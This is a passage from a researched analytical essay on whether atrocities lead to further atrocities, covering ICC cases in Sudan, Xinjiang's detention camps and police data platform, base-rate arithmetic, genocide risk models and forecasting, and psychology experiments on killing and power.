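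In Sudan, the ICC can prosecute crimes in Darfur, which the Security Council referred to it in 2005, but not the killings in Khartoum. It convicted its first Darfur suspect, the Janjaweed leader Ali Kushayb, in October 2025 and later sentenced him to 20 years. Bashir, his former minister Ahmed Haroun and a former defence minister are still wanted. Haroun, who faces 42 charges for his part in recruiting the Janjaweed, escaped from prison in 2023 and has been rallying support for the army, according to The New Indian Express' *ICC deputy prosecutor says Sudan's RSF hid war crimes in mass graves*.

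The ICC's investigation of the RSF is moving faster than the old cases did. In July 2026 the deputy prosecutor told the Security Council that new testimony was helping to link the crimes in El Geneina and El Fasher to senior perpetrators, but that the RSF had not answered requests to cooperate (allAfrica, *Investigations Into El Geneina and El Fasher in Darfur 'Have Made Progress'*). The investigation was still open in late October. The UN mission, which is not a court, had earlier reported "hallmarks of genocide" at El Fasher, and in July it concluded that the RSF's campaign amounted to genocide (ICTJ, *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF*, 2026). Sudan also sued the United Arab Emirates at the ICJ, alleging that it supported genocide, but the judges dropped the case in May 2025 because the Emirates had never accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes.

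### Do prosecutions deter or entrench?

There is only weak evidence that fear of prosecution helped to cause Myanmar's coup. A leader who expects to stand trial after losing power has a reason to hold on to it by any means. Some observers suspect that this was part of Min Aung Hlaing's motive, since he was due to retire in July 2021 and would have lost the protection of his office. But Suu Kyi had defended the army against the genocide charge at The Hague in December 2019, so her government was unlikely to hand him over, and the ICC's prosecutor did not request a warrant for him until almost four years after the coup. Frustrated ambition and a humiliating election result explain the timing at least as well.

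Bashir's case shows more clearly how little a warrant can do against a ruler in office. When the ICC issued its first warrant for him in March 2009, his government expelled 13 foreign aid organisations. He stayed in power for another ten years, and the generals who removed him, including Hemedti, never sent him to The Hague.

Studies of many countries are more encouraging. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, found that the court deters some governments, and also rebel groups that want to be seen as legitimate. The RSF should be one of these groups, since it has set up its own administration, promised to cooperate with the UN mission, and announced the arrest of Abu Lulu, a commander who appeared in videos of executions at El Fasher. Yet it never answered the mission's letter, and it attacked El Fasher less than three weeks after Kushayb's conviction.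 That verdict came more than twenty years after the crimes, which may have been too late to deter anyone.

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that the threat of prosecution gives leaders more reason to avoid atrocities, but that those who commit them anyway fight on because they can no longer count on a comfortable exile. Hemedti's recent conduct is consistent with the second effect. AFP's *Sudan RSF leader 'unleashes' fighters after army gains in Kordofan* (2026) reports that in July 2026, a day after his forces lost an important road to the city of El Obeid, he told them to consider themselves "unleashed". Earlier that month, UN investigators had warned that the RSF was using its El Fasher tactics around El Obeid, according to Global Issues' *‘El Obeid must not become the next crime scene’ warn UN investigators* (2026). But any commander losing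 ground might talk that way, even if he did not fear prosecution.

Two of the senior RSF commanders whom the UN panel named for their part in the attack on El Fasher, known as Al-Qubba and Al-Savana, defected to the Sudanese army in April and May 2026. The army gave them amnesty and they moved to Khartoum. Such deals may weaken the RSF and shorten the war, but they also show its remaining commanders that they can escape punishment by changing sides.

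## Xinjiang: suspects chosen by data systems

The authorities in Xinjiang, in China's far west, knew a great deal about the people they locked up, including their blood types and how much electricity they used, whereas the RSF fighters who entered El Fasher in 2025 knew almost nothing about most of the people they killed. From 2017 the Chinese authorities held an estimated one million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps without trial. Mass detention with torture is an atrocity because it is deliberate violence against prisoners, but as far as anyone outside China has been able to establish, it has not turned into mass killing in Xinjiang.

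### From the riots of 2009 to the camps

In July 2009, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, left 197 people dead by the official count, most of them from China's Han majority. In 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, far outside Xinjiang, and bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi. President Xi Jinping's government launched a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" that year and blamed some of the attacks on foreign groups. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) says the government controls information about the violence so tightly that outsiders can't tell how much of it had foreign links and how much came from local grievances.

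Officials were already suspicious of ordinary religious practice. *The Karakax List* (Zenz 2020) traces the camps to a May 2013 document in which the regional party told officials to separate "legitimate" from "extremist" religion and take a tough approach to re-education. In 2014 the region's party secretary sent 200,000 officials to live in villages and gather information about residents. Some counties were running re-education centres by the end of that year.

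Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary in August 2016. He came from Tibet, where he had sent 100,000 officials into villages and built police stations on street corners. In Xinjiang he spent about seven months recruiting police, building checkpoints and confiscating passports. The mass detentions began in late March or early April 2017. Zenz concludes that Chen mainly expanded what was already there and invented little. He also thinks Chen, Xi and Chen's predecessor may have agreed on the plan in Beijing in March 2016. His only evidence for such a meeting is that all three men were in the city, but the months of preparation make it likely that somebody had planned the campaign.

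The political scientists Greitens, Lee and Yazici offer another reason for the timing in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020). They argue that contacts between Uyghurs and Islamist militants in Syria and Southeast Asia alarmed Chinese leaders between 2014 and 2016. In Khlevniuk's account of 1937, a foreign threat similarly led Stalin to attack people he already distrusted at home. Alarm about foreign contacts would also explain why Chinese officials treated any link abroad as suspicious, but not why they detained people for having too many children.

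### Prisons replace the camps

Satellite images show that workers removed the fences and watchtowers from three camps in Karakax county in the first half of 2019. That December, officials announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. Many had gone to factories under supervision, and others to prison. In *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, Grose uses government reports and officials' diaries to argue that long prison sentences have replaced short internment.

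Human Rights Watch's *China Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) says that, by official figures, hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison. The Financial Times estimated in 2026 that the region could hold about 627,000 people without overcrowding, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Research Exposes China’s Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy*. This is an estimate of the buildings' capacity, not of how many people are held in them.

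Short detentions seem to have returned as well. *Xinjiang's repression of Uyghurs has evolved, not ended* (Zenz, 2026) reports that local authorities received quotas for such detentions in early 2023, and that officials detained residents for missing state ceremonies or owning fitness equipment. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an American anti-communist organisation where Zenz works, says that people who had refused state labour placements spent up to 15 days in deliberately harsh conditions. Much of this evidence comes from one former police officer, Zhang Yabo, so it is weaker than the evidence for the camps of 2017.

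### The evidence and the government's account

The evidence for the camps comes from satellite images, building contracts, leaked files and former detainees. The most authoritative assessment is OHCHR (2022), by the UN human rights office. Its staff interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detainees or had worked in the facilities. They found the allegations of torture credible and concluded that the abuses might amount to crimes against humanity. The interviewees had all managed to leave China, so they are not a representative sample, and the office did not endorse any estimate of the total number detained. China gave the office little opportunity to gather better evidence. According to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, the high commissioner asked for unrestricted access in 2018 and had no progress to report three years later.

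The Chinese government rejects nearly all of this. It said in March 2019 that it had arrested almost 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, and it describes the camps as vocational schools that keep people away from extremism. In 2019 a group of news organisations published the China Cables, a set of internal instructions and police bulletins. According to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that coordinated the work, the government called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Officials also say the policy worked, because by the end of 2019 Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack.

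That last claim may well be true, since a police force that watches everyone and detains a large share of young men will probably stop some attacks. But that does not show that the government needed to detain so many people to prevent them. The description of the camps as schools is much harder to believe. The internal files set a minimum stay of a year, sort the "students" into zones of regular, strict and very strict management, and require several officials to approve each release.

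### What the police app looked for

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police system that combines data about Xinjiang's residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officials use with it and had a Berlin security firm reverse engineer the code. The researchers could not log in, so they learned which tasks the app assigned to officials but not how the central system made its calculations.

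The platform drew on cameras with facial recognition, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Devices at some checkpoints also read the identifying numbers of people's phones without telling them. Officials collected more data by visiting homes, and separately the police took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including these:

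| Ground for suspicion | Examples in the app |
|---|---|
| Religion | Unofficial imams; people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Links abroad | People who had returned from abroad or had registered to travel |
| Daily habits | People who seldom used the front door, used too much electricity or stopped using a smartphone |
| Family size | People with more children than the law allowed |
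| Past punishment | People who had been through political education; people who had served sentences for the 2009 riots, and their families |

When the platform flagged somebody, an official received an alert with the person's details and the reason. If the reason was unusual electricity use, he visited the house and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, building work or "no explanation". He then recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, officers could receive instructions to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. Officials also searched phones for 51 "suspicious" network tools, including WhatsApp. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He said it came with the phone, and they demanded the receipt to check. She sent it, but they took him to a camp soon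 afterwards.

Much of this needed no advanced computing. Many rules were simple conditions, such as telling an official to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and the campaign punished officials it considered disloyal. A cautious official therefore had reason to recommend further investigation when in doubt, as Stalin's officers did when a prisoner gave them a name.

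### A thousand plotters and a hundred thousand suspects

Such a system can find huge numbers of suspects even if it is very accurate. Take an invented population of 10 million, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. The system catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 9,999,000 people. It produces

$$0.90\times 1{,}000=900$$

true suspects and

$$0.01\times 9{,}999{,}000=99{,}990$$

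false ones. Fewer than one suspect in a hundred is a plotter. An official who treats every flag as a confirmed threat will count 100,890 enemies, about 100 times the real number, while missing 100 real plotters. The same arithmetic lies behind the Gregory–Schröder–Sonin model of Stalin's police.

The first row of the table is this example, and the others change one number at a time:

| Real plotters | Innocent people wrongly flagged | True suspects | False suspects | Suspects per real plotter |
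|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 99,990 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | about 2 |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99,999 | about 1,000 |

The last row matters most for the claim that atrocity feeds paranoia. The number of plotters has fallen by 90%, but the system still flags about 100,000 people as suspects. A ruler who judged the danger by the number of flags would think nothing had improved, and might conclude that he needed to be harsher.

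A second, independent check would remove most of the errors. If investigators in the original example cleared 99% of the innocent suspects, about 1,000 would remain. Xinjiang's officials did check, but they cleared few people. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes a bulletin about one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. After "verification", officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps, detained 706 (3%) as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Even by their own sorting, the authorities sent 22 people to the camps for every one they treated as a criminal suspect.

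### How detention produced more suspects

The Karakax List, a leaked spreadsheet about detainees from one mainly Uyghur county who had relatives abroad, shows why officials detained people. The file carries no official stamps, but Zenz matched 337 people in it with identity records from other sources, which would have been very hard to fake. He found 484 people whom officials had sent for re-education. The most common reason was having too many children. Officials had labelled 116 people "untrustworthy", and for 98 of these the label referred to the decade of their birth, as in "untrustworthy person born in the 90s". In one such case, the official recommended the man's release and wrote that he had no extreme religious thoughts.

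A notification from the platform was one of the less common reasons, so the data system did not choose most of these suspects on its own. Village officials entered what they had seen in people's homes, and the platform combined it with police data and sent names back, often to the same officials. A police alert could therefore look like new evidence to the village even though it came from a neighbour's gossip.

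Punishment also became a reason for suspicion. One of the app's 36 types was people who had been through political education. Relatives of a person newly held for endangering security could also come under investigation, and a former detainee said that his family's identity cards had set off alarms at checkpoints ever since his arrest. In the Karakax List, officials counted detained relatives against a person when considering release. They decided to keep one man in a camp partly because many of his relatives, six of the seven they listed, were in detention.

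The rules themselves caused escalation, because each detention made more people count as suspicious, even if no official became more fearful and nobody confessed under torture. Soviet police had to beat the next name out of a prisoner, whereas police in Xinjiang could look it up in a family register. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, calls the mentality behind the campaign "political paranoia", but the rules would have produced many of the same results under an official who was obedient but not paranoid.

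The process had limits, however. In the final verdicts on 311 main detainees, officials recommended release for 74% and release after a full year for another 13%. Of the detentions with a listed date, 44% took place between April and June 2017 and another 27% between March and June 2018. Zenz suggests that the second wave followed a new deployment of village teams. The authorities were also enlarging the camps at the time. The number of people detained evidently depended on staff and space as well as on the number of suspects.

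The invented example assumes that the authorities wanted to find people planning violence, but they may have had a different aim. Human Rights Watch doubts that fighting terrorism was a central purpose of the platform, because so many of its rules had nothing to do with terrorism. If the purpose was obedience, detaining somebody who avoided flag-raising ceremonies was not an error. The quotas of 2023 also suggest that the aim was obedience, since officials apparently searched ten years of records for minor disobedience long after the attacks had stopped. A more accurate system would spare many people from detention if the government wanted to detain only terrorists, but it might help the government detain more people if it wanted obedience.

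### Does surveillance replace violence?

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu explains why better information might lead to more arrests. A ruler who cannot identify his opponents can keep the population quiet by providing things everyone enjoys, such as schools and clinics. Once surveillance tells him who the determined opponents are, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else, because the rest will struggle to organise without them. Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties that had received digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that had not yet received them. Surveillance led counties to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods, so repression increased as it became more targeted.

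Xinjiang suggests that surveillance solves only part of the dictator's dilemma. In Xu's theory it solves the dilemma because the ruler no longer depends on what people tell him. But Uyghurs who knew that the police might be listening stopped saying anything of substance, even to their families. The state could see where a person drove and whom he phoned, but not whether he was loyal. Officials treated this uncertainty as grounds for internment, and some entries in the Karakax List give as a reason that a person's "thinking is hard to grasp".

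In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces protest, using records of more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China and nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. People protest more on fine days, so the economists used the weather to estimate the technology's effect. Fine weather led to a smaller rise in unrest in places that had invested heavily in the technology. The companies that won the contracts also produced about 49% more software over the next two years, so spending on repression helped to pay for better tools. But the study measures protests rather than arrests or deaths, and fewer protests could mean that people were afraid, that their leaders were in prison, or both.

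In *Repression Technology*, Anita Gohdes (2020) used text classification to sort about 65,000 killings by the Syrian government between 2013 and 2015 into targeted and indiscriminate ones. The government killed people both where it left the internet on and where it restricted access, but a larger share of the killings were targeted where the internet stayed on. She argues that the open internet gave the security services information about whom to pursue. The result is an association, however, and the same pattern would appear if the government cut the connection because it was about to shell a town.

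Comparisons between countries also give little support to the hope that surveillance replaces violence. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report that dictatorships which increased digital repression also increased torture and killings of opponents. This does not prove that one causes the other, since rulers who face stronger opposition may do more of both, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if surveillance replaced violence. The 2026 evidence from Xinjiang is similar. After nearly ten years of close monitoring, the authorities still rely on prisons and, if the former officer is right, on detention quotas.

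### Why mass detention did not become mass killing

People have died in custody in Xinjiang, and no independent investigator has been able to count them. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, found no evidence of mass killing but concluded that China had committed genocide through sterilisation and other measures to prevent births. Xinjiang's official birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether the birth-prevention policy meets the legal definition of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy the group, but it shows that persecution can grow more severe without mass killing.

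Surveillance may be one reason why mass killing did not follow in Xinjiang. A government that can find anyone at any time has less need to kill people in case they become dangerous later. Suharto's government gained similar control through marked identity cards and family background checks, but only after it had killed half a million people. Chinese officials could reach that degree of control without a massacre. However, several other conditions also favoured detention, so this case can't establish that surveillance was the reason.

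One was money. Karakax county borrowed to build more space when it ran short, whereas the army in Aceh killed its prisoners after filling its jails in 1965. The county issued 2.48 billion yuan of bonds in 2018, and eight of the 25 projects they funded were connected to the camps. The government also wanted the detainees' labour. Of 230 release verdicts in the Karakax List, 50 mentioned a job, usually in an industrial park, and one allowed a man to work there while refusing to let him "graduate".

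The absence of war may matter more than either. Nearly all the genocides and politicides on Harff's list came during or just after a war, revolution or collapse of government, and Xinjiang had none of these. The Communist Party killed on a huge scale under Mao Zedong, and its troops shot unarmed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Its restraint in Xinjiang is therefore probably due more to its secure position than to a firm refusal to kill. If a war or a struggle for power put the leadership in danger, soldiers could use the same records to find where every "untrustworthy" person lived.

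The party also punished some of its own officials, but to enforce the campaign rather than to purge the party as Stalin did. It removed Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand county, after he released thousands of detainees on his own authority. His case also shows that the campaign still depended on people. The platform could produce 24,000 names in a week, but people had to visit the homes, make the arrests and guard the camps. More advanced AI might reduce that dependence.

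## What statistics and experiments say about repetition

Barbara Harff's comparison of crises gives some idea of how often one atrocity follows another, which seven hand-picked cases cannot do. A crisis was roughly three times as likely to lead to genocide or politicide if the country had already experienced either. But the estimate is uncertain, and even a reliable one would not show that the first killing caused the second.

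### Harff's 126 crises

Harff studied 126 "state failures" (revolutionary wars, ethnic wars and collapses of government) that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide followed in 35 of them, and she asked what distinguished those from the other 91. Epidemiologists use the same design, called a case–control study, for rare diseases. It let her compare Rwanda with other countries in crisis, such as Liberia and Nigeria, instead of with France, where the risk was negligible.

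Her final model uses six facts about a country in the year before the killing began: the amount of upheaval in the previous 15 years, a genocide or politicide since 1955, autocracy, low foreign trade, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, and an "exclusionary" ideology, one that justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. The model classifies about 74% of the crises correctly.

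The result for a previous genocide is an odds ratio of 3.39. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. If *p*₀ is the risk for a country without a previous genocide and *p*₁ the risk for an otherwise identical country with one, then

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=3.39\times\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities only when the risk is small. In the model, a country in crisis with none of the six risk factors has a 2.8% chance of genocide, and a previous genocide raises that to about 9%, roughly three times as high. An autocracy with a minority elite, little trade and a great deal of past upheaval already has a 52% chance, and a previous genocide raises that to 79%, about 1.5 times as high.

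The p-value is 0.09, meaning that if earlier genocides made no difference, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about nine times in a hundred. Harff's cutoff was 0.10, while many researchers require 0.05. If her test was two-sided, as is usual, her figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.8 to 14, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one. She argues that sampling error does not arise because she included every case. That is fair for describing those decades, but chance still matters when applying the ratio to later crises.

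She also tried other versions of the model:

| Change to the model | Odds ratio for a previous genocide | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (final model) | 3.39 | .09 |
| Any dispute over the elite's ethnicity, in place of a minority elite | 3.30 | .11 |
| Ethnic discrimination added | 2.71 | .17 |
| Infant mortality added | 3.50 | .08 |
| Membership of regional organisations in place of trade | 3.93 | .05 |
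| Membership of global organisations in place of trade | 3.78 | .05 |

The ratio stays well above 1 throughout, which gives some support to the link between earlier and later killing. The fall to 2.71 is the most interesting change, because governments that discriminate against a minority may have killed before, and may kill again, for the same underlying reason. If so, the simpler model's estimate for earlier killing includes some of the effect of discrimination.

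But atrocities could also cause discrimination, since a regime that has killed part of a minority might discriminate against the rest to keep it weak. Discrimination would then be one way the first atrocity leads to the next, and adjusting for it would hide part of a real escalation effect. The regression can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the drop is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

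Harff took her result as a sign of habituation, and concluded that it seems to add more to the risk than past war and upheaval do. The comparison is doubtful because her ratio for upheaval, 1.70, compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th, whereas the ratio for genocide compares countries that had one with countries that had none. The genocide variable also treats a massacre that ended five years ago the same as one that ended thirty years ago, although soldiers who got used to killing thirty years ago have mostly retired.

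### Countries, rulers and first episodes

Harff's model includes whether a country has had a genocide before, but not who carried it out. Harff counts the killings under Amin and Obote in Uganda as a single case only because they were less than two years apart. If the gap had been four years, Obote's reprisals would have counted as a repeat, even though a different ruler was attacking different people.

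After she merged Uganda's two episodes, and two in Pakistan for the same reason, her list contains only about eight repeats, in seven countries. Mao Zedong ruled China during both of its episodes, and Suharto commanded the killing in both of Indonesia's. In Rwanda, however, the government that killed Tutsi in 1994 was not the one that had done so in 1963, which had been replaced after a coup. Because the ratio rests on about eight events, some of them by different actors, it is weak evidence of how committing an atrocity affects an actor.

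Five of the eight repeats targeted the same group as before: Hutus in Burundi (twice), Tutsis in Rwanda, Kurds in Iraq and southerners in Sudan. The repeats in China, Indonesia and Congo targeted different groups. An escalation effect should spread violence to new groups, but most of these repeats look more like continuations of old, unsettled conflicts.

Harff worried that repeats in the same country might distort her model, so she ran it again with only the first episode in each country. She reports that the odds ratios hardly changed. This check can show only that the results for the other five factors don't depend on countries with repeated episodes. It can't test whether one genocide leads to another, because a country's first episode has no predecessor.

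### Repetition without any change in the killers

Suppose there are 1,000 regimes. A hundred of them are violent and have a 50% chance of committing an atrocity in any decade. The other 900 have a 2% chance. Each regime's chance stays the same, even after it commits an atrocity.

In the first decade, 50 of the violent regimes and 18 of the others commit an atrocity. An observer can't see which type each regime is, only what it did, and so divides them by their record:

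| Record in the first decade | Regimes | Violent ones among them | Atrocities expected in the next decade | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrocity | 68 | 50 | about 25 | 37% |
| None | 932 | 50 | about 43 | 4.6% |

In this example, regimes that have committed an atrocity are eight times as likely as other regimes to commit a new one. The odds ratio is about 12, more than three times Harff's, even though no atrocity caused another and the first was only a sign of which regimes were dangerous.

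Harff's model is better than this crude comparison because it adjusts for autocracy, ideology and other factors. But it can adjust only for traits that somebody has measured, and no dataset records how suspicious a leader was before he took power. One lasting trait, ethnic diversity, probably doesn't explain the repetition. Harff found that neither of the patterns of diversity she tested affected the risk once a crisis had begun, and The Society Pages' *The Crime of Genocide* also reports that diverse societies are no more prone to genocide than others. *Re-examining Risk Factors of Genocide* (2017), by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, revisits the same risk factors.

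Better data could separate the two explanations. One test uses the order of events. Imagine a second world in which all 1,000 regimes start out the same, with a 6.8% risk per decade, and a first atrocity raises a regime's risk to 37% for good. Both worlds have the same number of atrocities in the first decade and the same risk straight after one. Now count the regimes that commit atrocities in exactly two of three decades:

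| Order of events | If regimes never change | If the first atrocity raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Atrocity, atrocity, none | 13 | 16 |
| Atrocity, none, atrocity | 13 | 16 |
| None, atrocity, atrocity | 13 | 24 |

If regimes never change, the order of quiet and violent decades makes no difference. If the first atrocity changes them, a quiet decade is much more likely before it than after it, so the last pattern becomes more common. The two cases also differ in the risk for a regime that has never committed an atrocity. In the first case, that risk falls from 6.8% to 4.6% after one quiet decade and 3.3% after two, because the more violent regimes gradually commit atrocities and leave the group. In the second, it stays at 6.8%.

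Real decades are not interchangeable in this way. A regime that enters a civil war in its second decade would produce the "none, atrocity, atrocity" pattern even without an escalation effect. A difference of eight regimes in a thousand is also too small to detect when the record since 1955 contains only a few dozen cases.

A cleaner test would compare leaders who committed an atrocity with leaders who ordered one that failed by accident. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2009) used this idea in *Hit or Miss?* to compare assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that missed. For massacres, there are probably too few known failures to do the same.

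A more practical step would be to build datasets around rulers and armies instead of countries, and to record how many people each one arrested, watched or purged in the years before and after its first atrocity. Researchers could then at least see whether suspicion rose.

### Forecasting the next mass killing

The Early Warning Project, which keeps the list of mass killings, also publishes a forecast every year. It estimates the chance that a new mass killing will begin in each of about 168 countries within two years. Its model is a logistic regression, which adds up a country's risk factors, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the total into a probability:

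$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)}}$$

Here the *x*'s are the risk factors and the *b*'s are the weights. According to the Early Warning Project's *Methodology*, the weights are set by an "elastic net", a procedure that fits them to past cases but penalizes large weights. The penalty shrinks most weights and sets the least useful to zero, which helps keep the model from fitting quirks of past cases instead of general patterns. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because when two factors rise and fall together, the procedure may assign most of the weight to either one.

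The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, the edition for 2025–26, lists 30 risk factors. Six of them are about past or current killing:

- whether the country has had any mass killing since 1945
- the average yearly rate at which mass killings have begun
- whether one began in a specified recent year
- how many are under way now
- whether any current one targets several groups, or a broad group such as political opponents
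- whether each current one targets exactly one ethnic, racial, national or religious group

Like Harff's variable, these describe places. The Early Warning Project's separate *Methodology* page on risk factor sources counts killings by a country "or its predecessor", so a government's record can include killings by a state that no longer exists.

New mass killings are rare. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) says that they begin in about 1.4% of countries in a given year. The project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model*, which analyzes the model used in 2020, reports 33 new mass killings in 4,169 country-years since 1994, or about 0.8% a year. The average forecast for the two years 2024 and 2025 was 1.6%, which is closer to the rate since 1994 than to the 1.4% rate, which would come to nearly 3% over two years.

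In that analysis, 55% of the 33 mass killings began while another was already going on in the same country. The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2022) counted 15 countries with a mass killing under way at the end of 2021, or about one in eleven. If that share was typical, countries with a mass killing under way were about twelve times as likely as others to see a new one begin. This rough calculation does not adjust for war, poverty or anything else the countries had in common.

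It also doesn't mean that the same killers were moving on to new victims, because killing by a new perpetrator counts as a new episode too. The project's example is Afghanistan in 1996, when the Taliban began killing civilians during a war in which government forces were already doing so.

The forecasts of additional killings have the same ambiguity. For 2024–25 the Early Warning Project gave Myanmar a 10.1% chance of a new mass killing on top of the three it already had, about six times the average. The project thought the army might be unlikely to expand its targets, since it was already attacking so many groups, and pointed to the country's many other armed groups as possible perpetrators. The opposite problem arises in Sudan, where the project treats the RSF as a new perpetrator for its killings since 2023, although the force grew out of the militias of 2003.

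Burkina Faso shows how much weight the model gives to history. It rose from 29th to 6th in the 2024–25 ranking, partly because it had banned some political parties, but also because the project had only just recorded a mass killing by Islamist insurgents that began in 2019. That killing now raises the estimated risk of a mass killing by anyone in the country, including the army fighting the insurgents.

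The Early Warning Project warns that its model is not causal. For example, countries that have not accepted a particular UN human rights protocol have a higher estimated risk, but the project does not claim that persuading them to accept it would prevent a massacre. The same caution applies to past killings. The project lists a history of mass killing among its strongest predictors, along with a large population, high infant mortality and ethnic divisions. A history of mass killing is a more plausible cause than a large population, but its place in the model is not evidence that it causes further killing.

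The model's risk estimates are a weak warning sign for any single country. If every country with a risk of 4% or more counts as high risk, the model produces about twenty false alarms for each mass killing it correctly predicts. Its estimate for Sierra Leone stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003, but no new mass killing began there. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India ranked fourth of 168 countries in the 2025–26 edition with a risk of 7.5%, so a new mass killing is unlikely even in a country near the top of the list.

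### Why repression persists

Mass killings are too rare for year-by-year statistics, but lesser repression is common enough. Steven Poe and Neal Tate (1994), in *Repression of Human Rights to Personal Integrity in the 1980s*, scored 153 countries for each year from 1980 to 1987 on a five-level scale that covers political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings. Their model includes the country's score from the year before:

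$$R_t=a+b\,R_{t-1}+\text{other factors}$$

Last year's repression strongly predicts this year's, even after accounting for democracy, war, wealth and population. Democracy lowered repression, and war raised it.

Persistence of this kind is different from escalation. If *b* were 0.7 (an invented value) and a one-year crisis raised a country's repression score by one point, the score would still be 0.7 of a point higher the next year, 0.49 the year after and only 0.17 after five years. Repression would escalate from one bad year only if *b* were greater than 1, or if the crackdown made one of the other factors worse, for instance by starting a war. Escalation is also hard to detect on a five-level scale, because a regime that already has the worst score can't get a higher one.

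The selection problem also applies here. *b* can be high because last year's torture made this year's easier, or merely because the country still has the same ruler, police and enemies.

Christian Davenport and Benjamin Appel (2022), in *The Death and Life of State Repression*, look instead at whole periods of large-scale repression and ask separately why they begin, get worse, end and return. This is more relevant to whether one atrocity leads to others, because repression that never stopped is different evidence from repression that stopped and came back. They argue that governments tend to keep repressing until something disrupts the political arrangements behind the repression, and that democratisation matters most. That fits habituation in institutions better than a ruler's growing fear, although a dictator's fear would also stop mattering once voters had removed him.

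The Early Warning Project treats lesser repression as a warning sign of mass killing. It estimated Bangladesh's risk of a new mass killing in 2024–25 at 4.9%. If top leaders there began systematically approving or inciting political killings, the estimate would rise to 8%. This too is a correlation, but it suggests that researchers of torture and researchers of genocide are studying related behaviour.

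### Insects in a coffee grinder

Unlike country statistics, experiments can rule out a selection effect, because the researcher decides at random who commits the first act. Violent people are then as likely to be in the group that commits it as in the group that doesn't.

Andy Martens, Spee Kosloff, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Killing Begets Killing*, asked American university students to drop small bugs into a modified coffee grinder. The students believed the machine killed the bugs, but it left them unharmed. In a "practice" round, the experimenters had some students kill more bugs than others. All the students then had a short time to kill as many as they liked.

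In the first two studies, students who had killed more bugs in a practice round went on to kill more when they could choose how many to kill, but only if they saw some similarity between themselves and the bugs. Martens and colleagues thought that killing something similar to oneself is disturbing, and that killing more helps to justify having started. Their third study gave this some support. Among students who had killed more in the first round, those who killed more in the second reported a better change in mood.

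In 2010, members of the same group tested whether the students had simply got faster with practice, and reported that the first killing still had an effect. In 2012 they reported that individuals also killed more from one round to the next. Most of the work on this method has come from the same few researchers, so a large replication by others would be valuable.

A replication would be useful. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 studies from leading journals. Nearly all of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Effects that appear only in some participants, as this one did, are especially easy to find by chance in small samples.

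The insect studies also test only part of the claim, because the students had no reason to fear revenge. The studies may show that people justify violence by continuing it, which is a kind of habituation. But the students went on killing the same kind of victim a minute or two later, whereas the claim is about rulers who move on to new victims after months or years. It is also unclear what the result about similarity implies. Perpetrators usually insist that their victims are nothing like them, which by Martens and colleagues' reasoning should weaken the effect, but it might be stronger in a purge, where the victims are former comrades.

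### Power and distrust

In *Why Leaders Punish* (2015), Marlon Mooijman and colleagues came closer to testing paranoia. Across nine studies, they varied or measured participants' power and asked how participants would punish rule-breakers. Powerful participants trusted others less, cared more about deterrence, and preferred punishments that would frighten other people, such as naming offenders in public or setting a mandatory minimum sentence. Power did not make them more eager to give offenders what they deserved.

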